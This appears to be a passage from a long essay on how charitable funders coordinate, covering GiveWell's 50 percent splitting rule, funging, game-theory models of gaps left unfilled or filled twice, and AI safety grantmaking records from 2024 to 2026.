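The conversation also covered a rule that combines splitting with filling. The large funder pays half the gap, waits for individuals to give, and then pays half of what is left. If the gap is $100, it first pays $50. If individuals then give $20, $30 remains, so the large funder adds $15 and the project receives $85. If individuals give one dollar more, the large funder adds 50 cents less in the second round, so the project gains 50 cents.

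The second payment could cover any share b of the remainder instead of half. An individual's extra dollar then adds 1 − b dollars to the project. If b is 0, the rule is ordinary splitting. If b is 1, the project is sure to get its 100, but individual gifts have no effect. Any increase in b that reduces the shortfall also weakens the incentive to give.

In another version, the large funder makes a second payment only if it is needed to bring the project up to 80 percent of its gap. In the example, the project has 70 after individuals give, so the large funder adds 10. An extra dollar from an individual then has no effect, because the large funder adds a dollar less. But once individuals have given a total of 30, the project has reached 80 without a second payment, and each further dollar raises the project's total by a dollar. Donors would have to guess how much others will give to know whether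 their own gifts mattered.

GiveWell could also have announced how much it hoped to raise from individuals without saying what Good Ventures would give, but it considered this incompatible with its commitment to transparency.

### Should the large funder pay for everything?

In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Hoffman argued that Good Ventures should fully fund the top charities if they were the best use of its money, and otherwise leave them to other donors. Good Ventures planned to give away about $10 billion, so it could easily afford to fill the charities' funding gaps. Hoffman called partial funding "funding gap theater" and suggested refunds for donors who felt misled by it.

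GiveWell estimated at the time that the Against Malaria Foundation saved a child's life for roughly $3,500. Hoffman thought that leaving part of the foundation's funding gap open kept that figure true for individual donors but also meant that more children died of malaria.

Karnofsky replied that in 2015 his team had thought the top charities were only slightly better than Good Ventures' other uses for the money, and had been very unsure even of that. By that estimate, Good Ventures' money would have done slightly more good if it had filled every funding gap at these charities. But individuals would have moved their gifts elsewhere, and he guessed that the loss from this would have been larger than the gain. He also worried that a promise of full funding would be hard to take back.

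Their disagreement depends on what individuals would have done with the money. Hoffman had argued that displaced donors usually find something nearly as good. Karnofsky believed he had a good idea of where most of their money would go, and that it would do less good there, but he gave no figures in his reply.

Hoffman also compared the situation to a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. When the game is repeated, a good strategy is often to cooperate at first and stop only if the other side does not reciprocate. Hoffman therefore wanted Good Ventures to start by filling the gaps. It could survey GiveWell's donors and watch their behavior, and hold back only if they were shirking.

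Alice and Bob's situation is closer to the game of chicken than to a prisoner's dilemma. If Alice is certain that Bob will never pay, she does better by filling the gap herself (13 instead of 10), whereas in a prisoner's dilemma she would still refuse. In chicken, two drivers head toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A funder known to fill every gap is like a driver who always swerves. This gives some support to GiveWell's caution, though it does not show how many donors would have taken advantage.

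Someone who consulted for Open Philanthropy raised a related objection in an online discussion of Hoffman's critique. If two donors like the same project but have different second choices, it isn't obviously cooperative for one of them to pay for all of it. Another participant answered that both could fund whatever good projects they found first, without worrying about the other. If Alice and Bob each find half of the projects, each averages 15 in the table, the same as if they had split every project. This would work for two foundations of similar size. It would help a foundation less if it were dealing with thousands of individuals, because few of them could fill a large gap alone.

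Hoffman considered independence as another possible reason for partial funding. In 2013 GiveWell limited Good Ventures' share of GiveWell's own operating budget for this reason. If the two had fallen out, losing too large a grant would have forced GiveWell to shrink, and fear of that could have affected its judgment. GiveWell also wanted to stay accountable to individual donors. Karnofsky said independence played no part in the decision about the top charities.

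### How large is a fair share?

Hoffman thought 50 percent was too low if Good Ventures was going to pay only a fair share. Giving away 5 percent of $10 billion each year would come to about $500 million. GiveWell's other donors gave about $40 million to its recommended charities in 2015. If each side contributes in proportion to its means, Good Ventures' share is 500/540, or 93 percent. Hoffman expected this share to fall as other donors gave more, but to stay well above 80 percent for the time being.

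Hoffman also checked this for individual donors. Good Ventures was paying about $50 million toward the top charities, or 10 percent of the $500 million. Someone who earned $80,000 and gave a tenth of it to charity would match that share by giving the top charities $800 and spending the other $7,200 on anything else. He guessed that most GiveWell donors were already giving more than this.

The 93 percent figure compares everything that Good Ventures could give in a year with only the part of other donors' giving that went to GiveWell's charities, a weakness Hoffman partly acknowledged. If those donors' total charitable giving was three times that amount, or $120 million, Good Ventures' share would be 81 percent. Its share would fall to 50 percent only if the other donors' total charity budgets were $500 million. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but if a fair share depends on means,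 Good Ventures' share was probably well above half.

Karnofsky answered that a fair share should reflect what individuals might give in the long run. He expected their giving to grow, but to grow less if Good Ventures paid for everything. If Good Ventures had calculated its share from current giving, that share would also have fallen whenever individuals gave more, which is another form of funging. He thought 50 percent was within the plausible range, and because it was obviously a round number, donors could see that nobody had adjusted it to fit their behavior.

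This is a good argument for a fixed share, but it applies equally to a share of 80 percent. In the earlier example, the large funder would then have paid 80 and individuals 20, which would have filled the gap, and every dollar from individuals would still have counted in full. The case for 50 percent therefore depends on the hope that individuals would give much more in later years if Good Ventures left them room.

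### When gaps carry over

Splitting seems to delay funging rather than avoid it. The large funder does not react to other people's gifts at first, but Hoffman reports that Carl Shulman noticed it does react a year later, when it recalculates the gap.

Suppose a large funder pays half of a charity's gap every year, and any unmet need carries over. If a small donor gives the charity $100 this year, next year's gap is $100 smaller than it would have been, and the large funder pays $50 less. The unmet need that carries over is then $50 smaller, so the large funder pays $25 less the following year and $12.50 less the year after that. Over those three years, the large funder offsets $87.50 of the gift, which is a funging rate of 0.875, and the charity ends up only $12.50 better off.

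The result is less extreme if some needs lapse before anyone pays for them, for example because a charity misses the season for distributing bed nets. Suppose 10 percent of unmet needs lapse each year before the large funder pays half of the rest. Without the $100 gift, $10 of need would have lapsed in the first year, and the large funder would have paid $45. Of the remaining $45, $4.50 would have lapsed in the second year, and so on. These losses add up to about $18, which is the lasting effect of the gift. In general, if a share d of unmet needs lapses each year, the gift's lasting effect is 2d/(1 + d) of its face value.

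| Unmet needs that lapse each year | Lasting effect of a $100 gift |
|---|---|
| 10% | $18 |
| 25% | $40 |
| 50% | $67 |

Small donors therefore have the most effect when a need is urgent. In AI safety, a gift for a conference next month may be hard to offset later, while one toward a research post that the group would still want to fill next year is much easier to offset.

GiveWell knew about the problem in general terms. In 2014 a long-time supporter pointed out that all donations are eventually fungible, because a charity that receives too much in one year will probably get a lower recommendation in the next. GiveWell agreed that this had happened to the Against Malaria Foundation between 2011 and 2013. It considered some offsetting over long periods acceptable, and thought the link between one year's gifts and the next year's grants was loose. A year later, however, it described splitting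 as a way to avoid both funging and the appearance of it. Shulman thought donors should have had an estimate of the carryover effect alongside that assurance.

A large funder could reduce the effect by paying half of only the new needs, or by subtracting earlier unmet needs from its estimate of the gap. It would then have less control over how much each charity receives, and some older needs might never get funded.

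### What replaced the 50 percent rule

Good Ventures stopped using the rule for GiveWell's top charities in 2016, mainly because its advisers had changed their minds about the alternative uses of its money. *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)* (Karnofsky, 2016) compares a gift to the top charities with the "last dollar", the final dollar that Good Ventures would give from its existing wealth, perhaps decades later. In 2015 Karnofsky had thought the last dollar would do less good than a gift to the top charities. In 2016 he guessed, with very low confidence, that it would do more.

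To show why, he made a rough calculation using four independent ways in which the last dollar could turn out to be five times as good as a gift to the top charities. One was that work on AI risk or pandemics might come to need billions of dollars. If each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. Five times 0.34 is 1.7, so the last dollar would have a higher expected value than a gift to the top charities even if it were worth nothing in all other cases.

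Taken alone, this was a reason to give the top charities as little as possible. Karnofsky still recommended $50 million, close to the previous year's amount. He did not want to cut funding suddenly based on an unstable guess, because charities and other donors had made plans. He was also uncomfortable giving almost nothing to proven ways of helping poor people in order to save money for speculative projects, such as those on AI.

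Good Ventures then began working with Open Philanthropy to set its budget for the top charities based on its total giving and priorities, rather than on the size of the charities' funding gaps. In principle, this protects individual donors better, because a smaller gap no longer automatically reduces the next grant. But a gift to one top charity could still lead Good Ventures to move money to another within the same budget.

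Open Philanthropy kept splitting as its default for the hardest coordination problems, where it could not negotiate with the other funders. But Karnofsky regretted spending so much time on coordination in 2016. He had worried that he was missing something basic, and his critics kept raising the subject. He concluded that the value of the last dollar had deserved more of his attention.

### Guessing what an unknown funder will do

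Large funders can often do without these rules by agreeing on a split with each other. Funders in a shared grant round can also let software divide the cost, as in the S-process. But some donors have no way to reach the other funder.

One donor described wanting to support a project that already had an anonymous backer. The donor looked for a rule that both of them might think of independently. They could each pay half the funding gap, or each give half of what they would have given without knowing about the other. The donor chose the second rule. The donor's budget was probably much smaller than half the gap, and the two might have disagreed about how large the gap was.

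This is a reasonable guess, but it can leave the project short even if both funders make it. Suppose the gap is $100,000 and the funders, unaware of each other, had planned to give $20,000 and $90,000. Those grants would have slightly exceeded the gap. If each funder instead gives half of what it had planned, the project gets $55,000.

Charities have run into similar trouble with funders who could have talked to each other. Abraham Rowe (2022), in *Critiques of EA that I want to read*, warned that funders sometimes try so hard to avoid funging each other's donations that the charity gets too little money. A grantmaker at EA Funds replied that this did not seem to happen much between EA Funds, Open Philanthropy and the philanthropic arm of the crypto exchange FTX. Rowe had seen it about twice and did not think it was intentional. Several funders had wanted a project to be fully funded, but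 each expected someone else to pay and gave only part of the amount or nothing. The charity then had to go back to them with a new request.

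## Why a funding gap can vanish or be filled twice

The funders in Rowe's two cases did not know each other's plans and, unlike donors in the giver's dilemma, were probably not waiting on purpose. The same ignorance can also cause *double-filling*, where two or more funders each pay for the same gap and more money arrives than can be used well.

### Four reasons funders misjudge a gap

Suppose a lab needs $200,000 for another year, and two foundations would each be willing to pay all of it. If both decide in the same week, each sees a budget with nothing committed, and the lab can't tell either one what the other will do. Shared grant rounds can have the same problem. In 2026, Lightcone Commons closed applications for its first round on August 23, and SFF didn't publish the results of its main round until September 30. For more than five weeks, a project could be waiting to hear from both.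 Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were funding both rounds, so they were better placed than an outside donor to notice an overlap.

A delay between deciding on a grant and publishing it makes such collisions more likely. Say each foundation considers the lab once a year, on a date unrelated to the other's, and publishes its grants three months after deciding. There is then about a 44 percent chance (1 − 0.75²) that the second foundation decides before it can read about the first one's grant. With a one-month delay, the chance is 16 percent.

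Some real delays are longer than three months. Manifund reports that the Long-Term Future Fund's recorded giving for 2026 rose from $0.3 million to $0.69 million in the second half of October because seven grants from the first quarter had only just appeared in its database. Published estimates of future giving can also be too low. SFF's Freedom Track recommended $31.2 million in 2026 after an estimate of $2 million to $4 million, and Lightcone Commons expected to give $15 million to $25 million in a round that grew to about $45 million. A donor who relied on those estimates would have seen funding gaps that were about to close.

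A public claim that an area is neglected can also send several donors there at once. In late 2024 an evaluator from SFF's latest round published an overview of underfunded AI safety work. One reader replied that it had persuaded them to sell an extra $200,000 of their OpenAI shares so they could donate quickly. If several readers respond like this and choose the same example from the overview, it stops being underfunded before any of them finds out.

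Finally, each funder may assume that another will pay. The Navigation Fund, technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced that it would give $20 million a year to AI safety. According to Manifund, the money seems not to have materialized, and the plan is no longer on the foundation's website. Any gap that another funder left for the Navigation Fund to fill would have stayed open, though there is no record of a funder doing this.

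### One gap that any funder could fill

In what economists call a *volunteer's dilemma*, one person's sacrifice is enough for everybody. When the electricity fails in a street, every household benefits if someone calls the power company, but each would rather someone else did it. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020) applies the idea to people evacuating a building who could stop to rescue someone injured. In its model, everyone receives a benefit U if at least one person volunteers, and each volunteer loses K.

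For funders, U is the good done by filling the gap, and K is the good that the money would have done at the payer's marginal grant. Suppose there are n funders and each stays out with probability q. A funder that pays gets U − K. A funder that stays out gets U unless the other n − 1 all stay out too, so on average it gets U × (1 − q^(n−1)). If paying were better, everyone would pay, and each would then prefer to leave it to the others. If staying out were better, nobody would pay, and each would then prefer to step in. The two amounts must therefore be equal, which gives:

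q^(n−1) = K / U

chance that nobody pays = q^n = (K / U)^(n/(n−1))

chance that exactly one pays = n × (1 − q) × (K / U)

If K is half of U and there are two funders, q, the chance that a given funder doesn't pay, is 0.5. They leave the gap unfilled 25 percent of the time and both pay 25 percent of the time. With five funders, q is the fourth root of 0.5, or about 0.84, so each pays 16 percent of the time. They leave the gap unfilled about 42 percent of the time, and two or more of them pay about 18 percent of the time.

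The same arithmetic applies even if a foundation chooses for firm reasons rather than at random, as long as the other funders cannot predict its choice.

Selfishness does not cause the errors, since they also occur when the funders share the same values and each cares equally about money that the others spend elsewhere. The total good is then U × (1 − q^n) + K × nq on average, and it is highest at the same value of q. With U at 2, K at 1 and two funders, the average total is 2.5. It would be 3 if one of them were known to be the payer. Even funders who agree about everything cannot reach 3 by all following the same rule, because they need some way to tell which of them should pay.

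The ratio of K to U has a large effect on which error is more common:

| Cost as a share of value (K/U) | Funders | Nobody pays | Exactly one pays | Two or more pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 13% | 33% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 42% | 40% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 76% | 22% | 3% |

For the grants that Coefficient rated as two to five times as good as Good Ventures' marginal grant, K/U would be between 0.2 and 0.5. If other funders also recognize such grants, there is a serious risk that the same gap will be filled twice. Projects only a little better than the marginal grant are more likely to get nothing.

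Experiments on the game give reason to doubt the jump from 25 to 42 percent. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), which reviews these experiments, reports that each person volunteers less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but that researchers typically don't find the predicted fall in the chance that anybody volunteers. The theory may therefore be too pessimistic about what happens when more funders enter a field.

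The model also treats a gap as all or nothing, whereas $150,000 would keep the lab in the example open for nine months. If each extra dollar raises the chance of success a little, having more players can make success more or less likely, according to the same paper. The model also gives funders only one chance, but a lab that gets nothing in June can apply elsewhere in July, so many of the empty gaps in the table would be delays. A second grant is harder to undo once the money has been sent.

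Some projects need more than one funder. Coefficient Giving points out that if a group limits the share of its income that comes from Good Ventures, a dollar from another funder can let Good Ventures give roughly one more dollar. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) describes a version of the game that fits such cases, in which at least k people must volunteer and those who do bear the cost even if too few join them. Suppose there are three funders, two of them must pay, and paying costs each one half the value. A payment now matters only if exactly one of the other two pays. Setting the chance of that equal to K/U, the ratio of cost to value, gives 2q(1 − q) = 0.5, so each funder pays with probability q = 0.5. The project falls short half the time, and in three-quarters of those failures one funder has paid for nothing. Nobody paying is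 also a stable outcome, because a single gift achieves nothing.

Real funders also differ in ways that others can see, such as size. If everyone expects the largest funder to pay, and it does, the gap gets filled exactly once. This convention works until the largest funder runs out of staff or changes its priorities without the others noticing.

### Several gaps to choose from

Funders usually choose among many gaps, so they face a different problem, which is how to spread out across them. Physicists and economists have studied this as the *Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem*, named after the cheap fixed-price restaurants once popular with laborers in Kolkata. *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (2013) describes a version in which all customers choose a restaurant at the same time. Each restaurant can serve only one customer, and any others who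 chose it go hungry.

If n funders each pick one of r equal gaps at random, the chance that exactly m of them pick a particular gap is:

C(n, m) × (1/r)^m × (1 − 1/r)^(n−m)

Suppose five funders each pick one of five gaps at random, independently of each other. The chance that nobody picks a given gap is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The chance that exactly one funder picks it is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, which leaves about 26 percent for two or more. On average, the five funders fill 3.4 gaps. They fill all five less than 4 percent of the time, although they have exactly enough money to do it. If the numbers of funders and gaps were equal and very large, about 63 percent of the gaps would be filled.

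| Situation | Gap stays empty | One funder pays | Two or more pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five funders, five equal gaps | 33% | 41% | 26% |
| Ten funders, five equal gaps | 11% | 27% | 62% |
| Five funders, one gap widely called neglected: that gap | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| The same situation: each of the other four gaps | 59% | 33% | 8% |

The ten-funder row shows what happens if money grows faster than the number of good projects. A claim that a gap is neglected is most useful to the first donor who acts on it. In the last two rows, each funder picks the publicized gap with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Together they fill only 2.6 gaps on average, fewer than if they had ignored the publicity and chosen at random.

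Random choice is a crude assumption, since funders investigate before they give and no two gaps are equally good. But better judgment does not necessarily help funders spread out, because if they all rank the projects correctly, they all want the same one. *Statistics of the Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem* (2010) found that several seemingly more intelligent rules did worse than random choice in the restaurant problem. In the same paper, the share of restaurants in use rose to about 80 percent when customers tended to return to their last choice, but less so the more crowded it had been. Funders behave somewhat like this when they keep supporting the same grantees but drift away from those with many other supporters.

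The surest solution is to assign every customer a restaurant, but a small group that meets repeatedly may not need assignments. *The Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem and Resource Utilization* (2007) notes that a few rational players can sustain a perfect division among themselves, and that the problem becomes difficult when there are so many players that nobody can rely on anyone else's actions. A dozen AI safety funders are few enough to try coordinating without assignments, but thousands of newly rich employees of AI companies are too many.

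### The technical safety gap of 2024

Technical safety research, which looks for ways to make AI systems themselves safer, is a real case to compare with the models. The evaluator's overview estimated that Good Ventures supplied more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety. Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work, and the evaluator guessed that organizations doing that work had access to only about a quarter of philanthropic money. In the SFF round, those organizations had faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than others. Technical nonprofits such as FAR.AI were still eligible for Good Ventures' money, but the evaluator thought Open Philanthropy was probably underfunding them, partly because it had struggled to hire grantmakers. SFF gave over $19 million in that round, more than the $5 million to $15 million it had planned, and gaps remained.

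Someone else had counted $28 million for technical safety in 2024 in Open Philanthropy's public grants database that autumn. About two-thirds of it was for tests of what AI models can do. Excluding those tests, funding had fallen by about 80 percent since 2022. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy replied that two months of the year remained and that some approved grants were not yet on the website. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) gives the final figure as roughly $50 million. Donors who relied on the database would have seen little more than half of that total. The two figures may not cover exactly the same grants, but late decisions and late publication probably explain much of the difference.

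The gap was still real. Berger wrote in March 2025 that this rate of spending had been "too slow" and that Open Philanthropy was now catching up. The two main reasons he gave were that qualified senior staff had been hard to find and that earlier technical grants had produced disappointing returns. He thought Open Philanthropy had not noticed quickly enough that better AI models were making technical research more productive.

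Neither reason is the kind of coordination failure found in the models. Open Philanthropy's reason for leaving the gap open was not that it expected another funder to pay. Other funders may have relied on it too much, although several had said publicly that its technical team was tiny.

It is also unclear how much money the field could have used. Peter Favaloro, who took over the technical grants in late 2024, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back spending, but said that when his team looked for what it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. This does not prove that the gap was small, because a funder that advertises little and has no open application form will hear of few projects. Part of the gap may have been projects that nobody had started because nobody was offering to fund them.

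JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager, had already started AISTOF in September 2023 to pool several donors' money and give it out quickly. Schmidt Sciences' early profile, *JueYan Zhang*, reports that the fund had raised more than $10 million and paid out more than $7 million. It has since raised over $30 million and committed more than 150 grants, according to Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*. These grants also cover governance and audits of AI systems, and AISTOF publishes no breakdown, so its technical spending in 2024 is unknown. Coefficient later wrote that it was glad AISTOF had been funding technical work independently before Coefficient expanded.

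The expansion came quickly. In February 2025 Schmidt Sciences announced 27 projects under a $10 million safety programme. By March Open Philanthropy had a new technical team and an open request for proposals worth at least $40 million over the next few months. By the end of the year FAR.AI, the overview's example of a technical group that was probably underfunded, had commitments of over $30 million from several funders.

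Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences were probably responding to progress in AI, which every funder could see, rather than to the overview. Open Philanthropy's search for a senior technical grantmaker had already failed by late 2024, so it must have planned to expand before the overview appeared. Schmidt Sciences must also have invited and reviewed proposals well before February. Funders can therefore move to fill the same gap even if nobody advertises it.

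Coefficient does not publish a later figure comparable to the $50 million. Its funding for the wider portfolio, which also covers security and fieldbuilding, reached $351 million in 2025. If technical research kept its share of about 30 percent, it received around $105 million that year, and probably more, since this was the area Coefficient most wanted to expand. In August 2026, Coefficient committed $352 million across the same portfolio, slightly more than in all of 2025. It recently recommended over $70 million across two years for a single technical group, Redwood Research.

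The evaluator had predicted that the most pressing gaps would probably be better covered within a couple of years, which made late 2024 a good time to give. That prediction seems right for technical research. A donor who paid a researcher's salary that winter probably caused several months of extra work, while a similar gift in late 2025 was more likely to replace money from Open Philanthropy. Coefficient now describes people as scarcer than promising projects, so a typical technical group may no longer be short of money. There is less evidence about the areas Good Ventures had left, and the growth of technical funding does not show that the gaps there closed.

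### The Long-Term Future Fund's niche

The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants to individuals and new projects, mostly on risks from AI. In late 2024 it asked donors for support, arguing that almost nobody else did this work at a reasonable scale. It supported researchers outside the large labs, helped people change careers, and took on odd or controversial projects quickly. It argued that most large funders made grants of at least several hundred thousand dollars, accepted applications only at certain times, or worried too much about their reputation.

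The fund thought doing this properly would take well over $1 million a year, since $1 million pays for about ten years of one person's work. It accepted that training programmes had taken over part of its role in helping people start careers, but doubted that others would soon replace the rest. In January 2022, when its managers discussed closing it, they hoped other organizations would take over its main functions. Almost three years later, many of those organizations had not appeared.

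Its giving then fell to $1.2 million in 2025, across 20 grants, from $5–6 million a year through 2024, according to Manifund. That was barely the minimum it had named a few months earlier. It closed in August 2026, having made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017, according to EA Funds, which housed it.

*Closing the LTFF*, the announcement by the fund's outgoing managers, mentions that other grantmakers had set up large programmes for technical research, career changes, policy and fieldbuilding, which suggests the gap had partly closed. The managers also wanted to spend their time on other work. The fund's lead wrote that many of the grants he had been most excited about carried legal or reputational risks for the charity that hosted the fund, so he had begun to limit what he considered. These were the unusual grants that the fund had called its specialty, and other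 funders may not have been making them.

The timing suggests that the niche was poorly covered in 2025, when the Long-Term Future Fund had largely withdrawn and BlueDot had barely begun. BlueDot is now the most active maker of small grants, with 1,276 grants totaling $9.15 million, but it made only 27 of them, worth about $12,000 in total, before 2026. Open Philanthropy's career grants and Manifund's platform covered part of the niche, and there is no count of good applicants who got nothing that year, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

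Other funders would have had trouble seeing it. The fund's last narrative report on its grants covers up to March 2024, and its database has been months behind. Someone who read only its 2024 appeal could reasonably have believed in mid-2025 that the fund was still giving $5 million a year. A gap could stay open this way because each funder assumes another will pay, although nobody has said they held back for this reason.

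The fund did refer some applications to other funders. Linch Zhang, one of its managers, mentions at least two in an earlier report on its grants. When the fund closed, it moved almost all its live applications to Lightcone Commons where it had permission. Of the roughly $3.7 million it had left, about $2.8 million was for existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone's first round, and about $0.9 million was to start the Transformative AI Fund. Applicants therefore had another possible source of funding on the day the closure was announced.

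Small donors had a harder time, because those who relied on tested pooled funds lost two of them within months. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that the new fund has a different team and scope, so an earlier evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund does not cover it. Longview is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund.

Early-stage AI safety work now has many possible funders. BlueDot offers new organizations $20,000 to $200,000, the Transformative AI Fund typically gives less than $150,000, and Manifund's Falcon Fund gives mostly between $25,000 and $150,000. EA Funds argues that early-stage work still needs more money, but that the main shortage is of organizations able to use it. If that shortage continues, the same few promising founders will attract several offers, and the ten-funder row in the table will be more relevant than the five-funder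 row.

### Is there evidence of double-filling?

The clearest evidence would be a project returning a grant, or a funder reducing one, because someone else had already paid. None of the accounts of the technical safety gap or the Long-Term Future Fund describes such a case. Manifund's bulletin records one withdrawn award, a grant to an individual researcher that SFF recommended in October 2026, but SFF withdrew it because of his public statements.

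Double-filling would be hard to detect even if it were common. A group with more money than it asked for can hire sooner, build up reserves or request less the next year, as the Turkish animal charity did, and none of these looks like waste from outside. A grant list that shows three funders behind one lab does not prove double-filling, because the funders may have agreed to share the cost or the lab may have tripled its plans.

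Identifying a gap that was filled twice requires knowing how much money the project could use well at the time, when each funder decided, and what each knew about the others. Funders ask applicants how much they could use but rarely publish the answers. Unfilled gaps are easier to notice because a project that runs out of money has good reason to tell people. Shortfalls therefore probably look more common in the public record, relative to double-filling, than they are.

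## Shared grant records and shared applications

Funders can avoid many of these errors by sharing more information. They can publish the grants they have made, show each other the applications they are reviewing, or tell each other what they plan to fund and what they have turned down.

The lab that needs $200,000 has approached two foundations. If the first pays and publishes the grant before the second decides, the second can see that the gap is filled. Sharing applications helps prevent a different error, where a gap stays open because the funders who would have filled it never heard of it. Both foundations can then read the lab's request, but each may still expect the other to pay. Sharing intentions can resolve this. If the first foundation says it will give $120,000, the second can give the remaining $80,000, and if the first refuses, the second knows not to wait. But whichever foundation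 announces its plan first faces the giver's dilemma again.

### What funders publish

Coefficient lists its grants on the web pages of its funds. In 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, each entry had a title, a recipient, a focus area, an amount and a date. A donor could see who had received money, but not how much more the recipient could use or which other funders it had asked.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes a table after each main round. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that the table shows each organization's total and how much of it came from each group of evaluators. In that round the fund also introduced pledges to match outside donations to an organization at a stated rate. Publishing these pledges lets donors know, before they give, how the funder will respond.

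EA Funds keeps a database of grants by its pooled funds, including the Long-Term Future Fund. Manifund shows open proposals, pending offers and completed payments. At one point its page for the grantmaking.ai round had $239,650 in pending offers, so other donors could see which projects were about to be paid. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* covers 331 grants by 22 people who choose projects on Manifund's behalf, and includes their reasons.

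In August 2026 Manifund launched *Trace*, a database that combines many funders' records and draws on public sources. By November 1 it covered $3.5 billion in more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders. Manifund's notes to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* explain how it estimated each funder's giving.

### What the records leave out

Coefficient announced its $160 million grant to Resolution in July 2026, but Manifund reports that it was still missing from the public list on November 1. The grant of over $70 million to Redwood Research and the $10 million grant for Tsimerman's institute were also missing. The three grants total at least $240 million. Coefficient's two main lists of AI grants contained about $287 million for 2026, so a donor who relied on them would have missed nearly half of the combined total.

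For 2025, Coefficient said it had committed $351 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, but it listed only $324.3 million under its main AI fund. Some of the work may appear under its global catastrophic risks fund, where it listed another $85 million, so the $27 million gap doesn't prove that any grants went unlisted. The $85 million figure had been $97 million two weeks earlier, in mid-September 2026. Manifund concluded that Coefficient sometimes changes a grant's date or category after publishing it.

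Other funders' lists have similar gaps:

| Record | Itemized publicly | Fuller total | Share itemized by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, all years | 700 grants, $30.6m | 823 grants, $35.5m | 86% |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2026 | 13 grants, $0.69m | 18 grants, $1.52m | 45% |
| BlueDot's rapid grants | 851 grants, $2.09m | 1,181 grants, $3.50m | 60% |
| AISTOF's giving, in Trace | about $4m | about $47m, mostly estimated | 9% |

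The fuller totals for the Long-Term Future Fund and BlueDot come from their own websites. The Long-Term Future Fund's website and the database agree exactly for 2025, so the database seems to catch up eventually, but this may take a long time. If a grant takes seven months to appear, as some of the fund's 2026 grants did, the earlier calculation for two foundations gives an 83 percent chance that the second decides before it can read about the first one's grant.

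Adding funders' grant lists together can give a misleading total even when each list is complete. Manifund's 2025 regranting cycle runs into the second quarter of 2026, so it includes a $200,000 grant from February 2026 that a calendar-year list would put under 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists recommendations, which can change before payment. It reduced the total for its 2026 main round from $64.58 million to $63.13 million within about two weeks of the announcement.

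Grant records are more useful for learning who has supported a group over several years than for finding out whether it needs money this month. Lightcone Commons had published no results from its first round by November 1, but on that day the forecasting company Manifold Markets said the round's funders had decided to give it $275,000. A donor considering Manifold Markets that week would have learned more from the company than from any database.

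### One application for several funders

Applicants often answer the same questions for each funder. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, a 2026 post by the team behind a public database of AI safety projects, describes groups filling in five slightly different forms. A common application saves them this repetition and lets funders find projects outside their own networks.

In 2023, the Nonlinear Network invited AI safety projects to submit one application for many funders to read. It attracted about 500 applications, and its reviewers' favorable comments helped the case for a $30,000 grant that two donors made through Manifund. But by that autumn, outsiders could not establish how much money the network had moved or whether it was still running. The number of applications shows that applicants wanted a common form, but it is little evidence of whether funders used it, since funders can read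 an application without funding the project.

grantmaking.ai began with some money of its own. The donor Anton Makiievskyi provided $1 million for a round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000, with three reviewers. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* asked applicants to update their pages if they received money elsewhere during the round. This reduces the risk of double-filling but makes funging more likely.

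The round received 581 applications. The team screened out 143, the reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 projects shared the $1 million, an average of about $30,300 each. At least 58 endorsed applications therefore got nothing from the round. This appears to conflict with the team's comment at launch that there seemed to be more funding than great applicants and that someone would probably pay the full cost of a good project. Other donors may have funded some of the 58, or the reviewers may have endorsed projects that were promising but not great.

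At first the team hoped to distribute about $1 million a month if the round went well. In its August 14 retrospective, it said it had "many ideas for the future" but would need time to finalize its plans. By November 1 it had not announced a second round.

Lightcone Commons imported recent live applications from grantmaking.ai, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund into its first round, and emailed the applicants so they could update them. The Commons' own form has four required sections, and applicants can edit it after submission as their plans or funding change. Foundations can also import proposals they are already considering and look for other funders to share the cost.

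Participating funders can read every application and nearly all the evaluations before they commit any money. Each also shares its intentions by entering the order in which it would fund projects, and the software simulates how the funders would divide the costs. If one changes its budget or order, the others can respond, and the round ends only when all of them approve their final grants. They then have two months to pay, and Lightcone Commons bars any funder that misses the deadline from later rounds. This makes a stated intention more dependable than the Navigation Fund's announcement of $20 million a year.

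Outsiders see much less of this. At launch, Lightcone Commons published a tentative amount for each funder, including $10 million from Tallinn if others gave $10 million. By November 1, its site listed amounts for only two funders and no longer mentioned the anonymous donors.

A project may also need a minimum amount before any of the money is useful. Someone who volunteers in AI safety alongside a full-time job suggested that grantmaking.ai let donors make conditional pledges, which would take effect only if the total was enough for the applicant to quit their job. The team replied that applicants could set a higher minimum, such as $30,000 for six months, and receive at least that much or nothing. This works if one funder is willing to pay the minimum. If three funders would each have to give $10,000, conditional pledges would protect each from paying for a project the others do not support.

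### Privacy and public refusals

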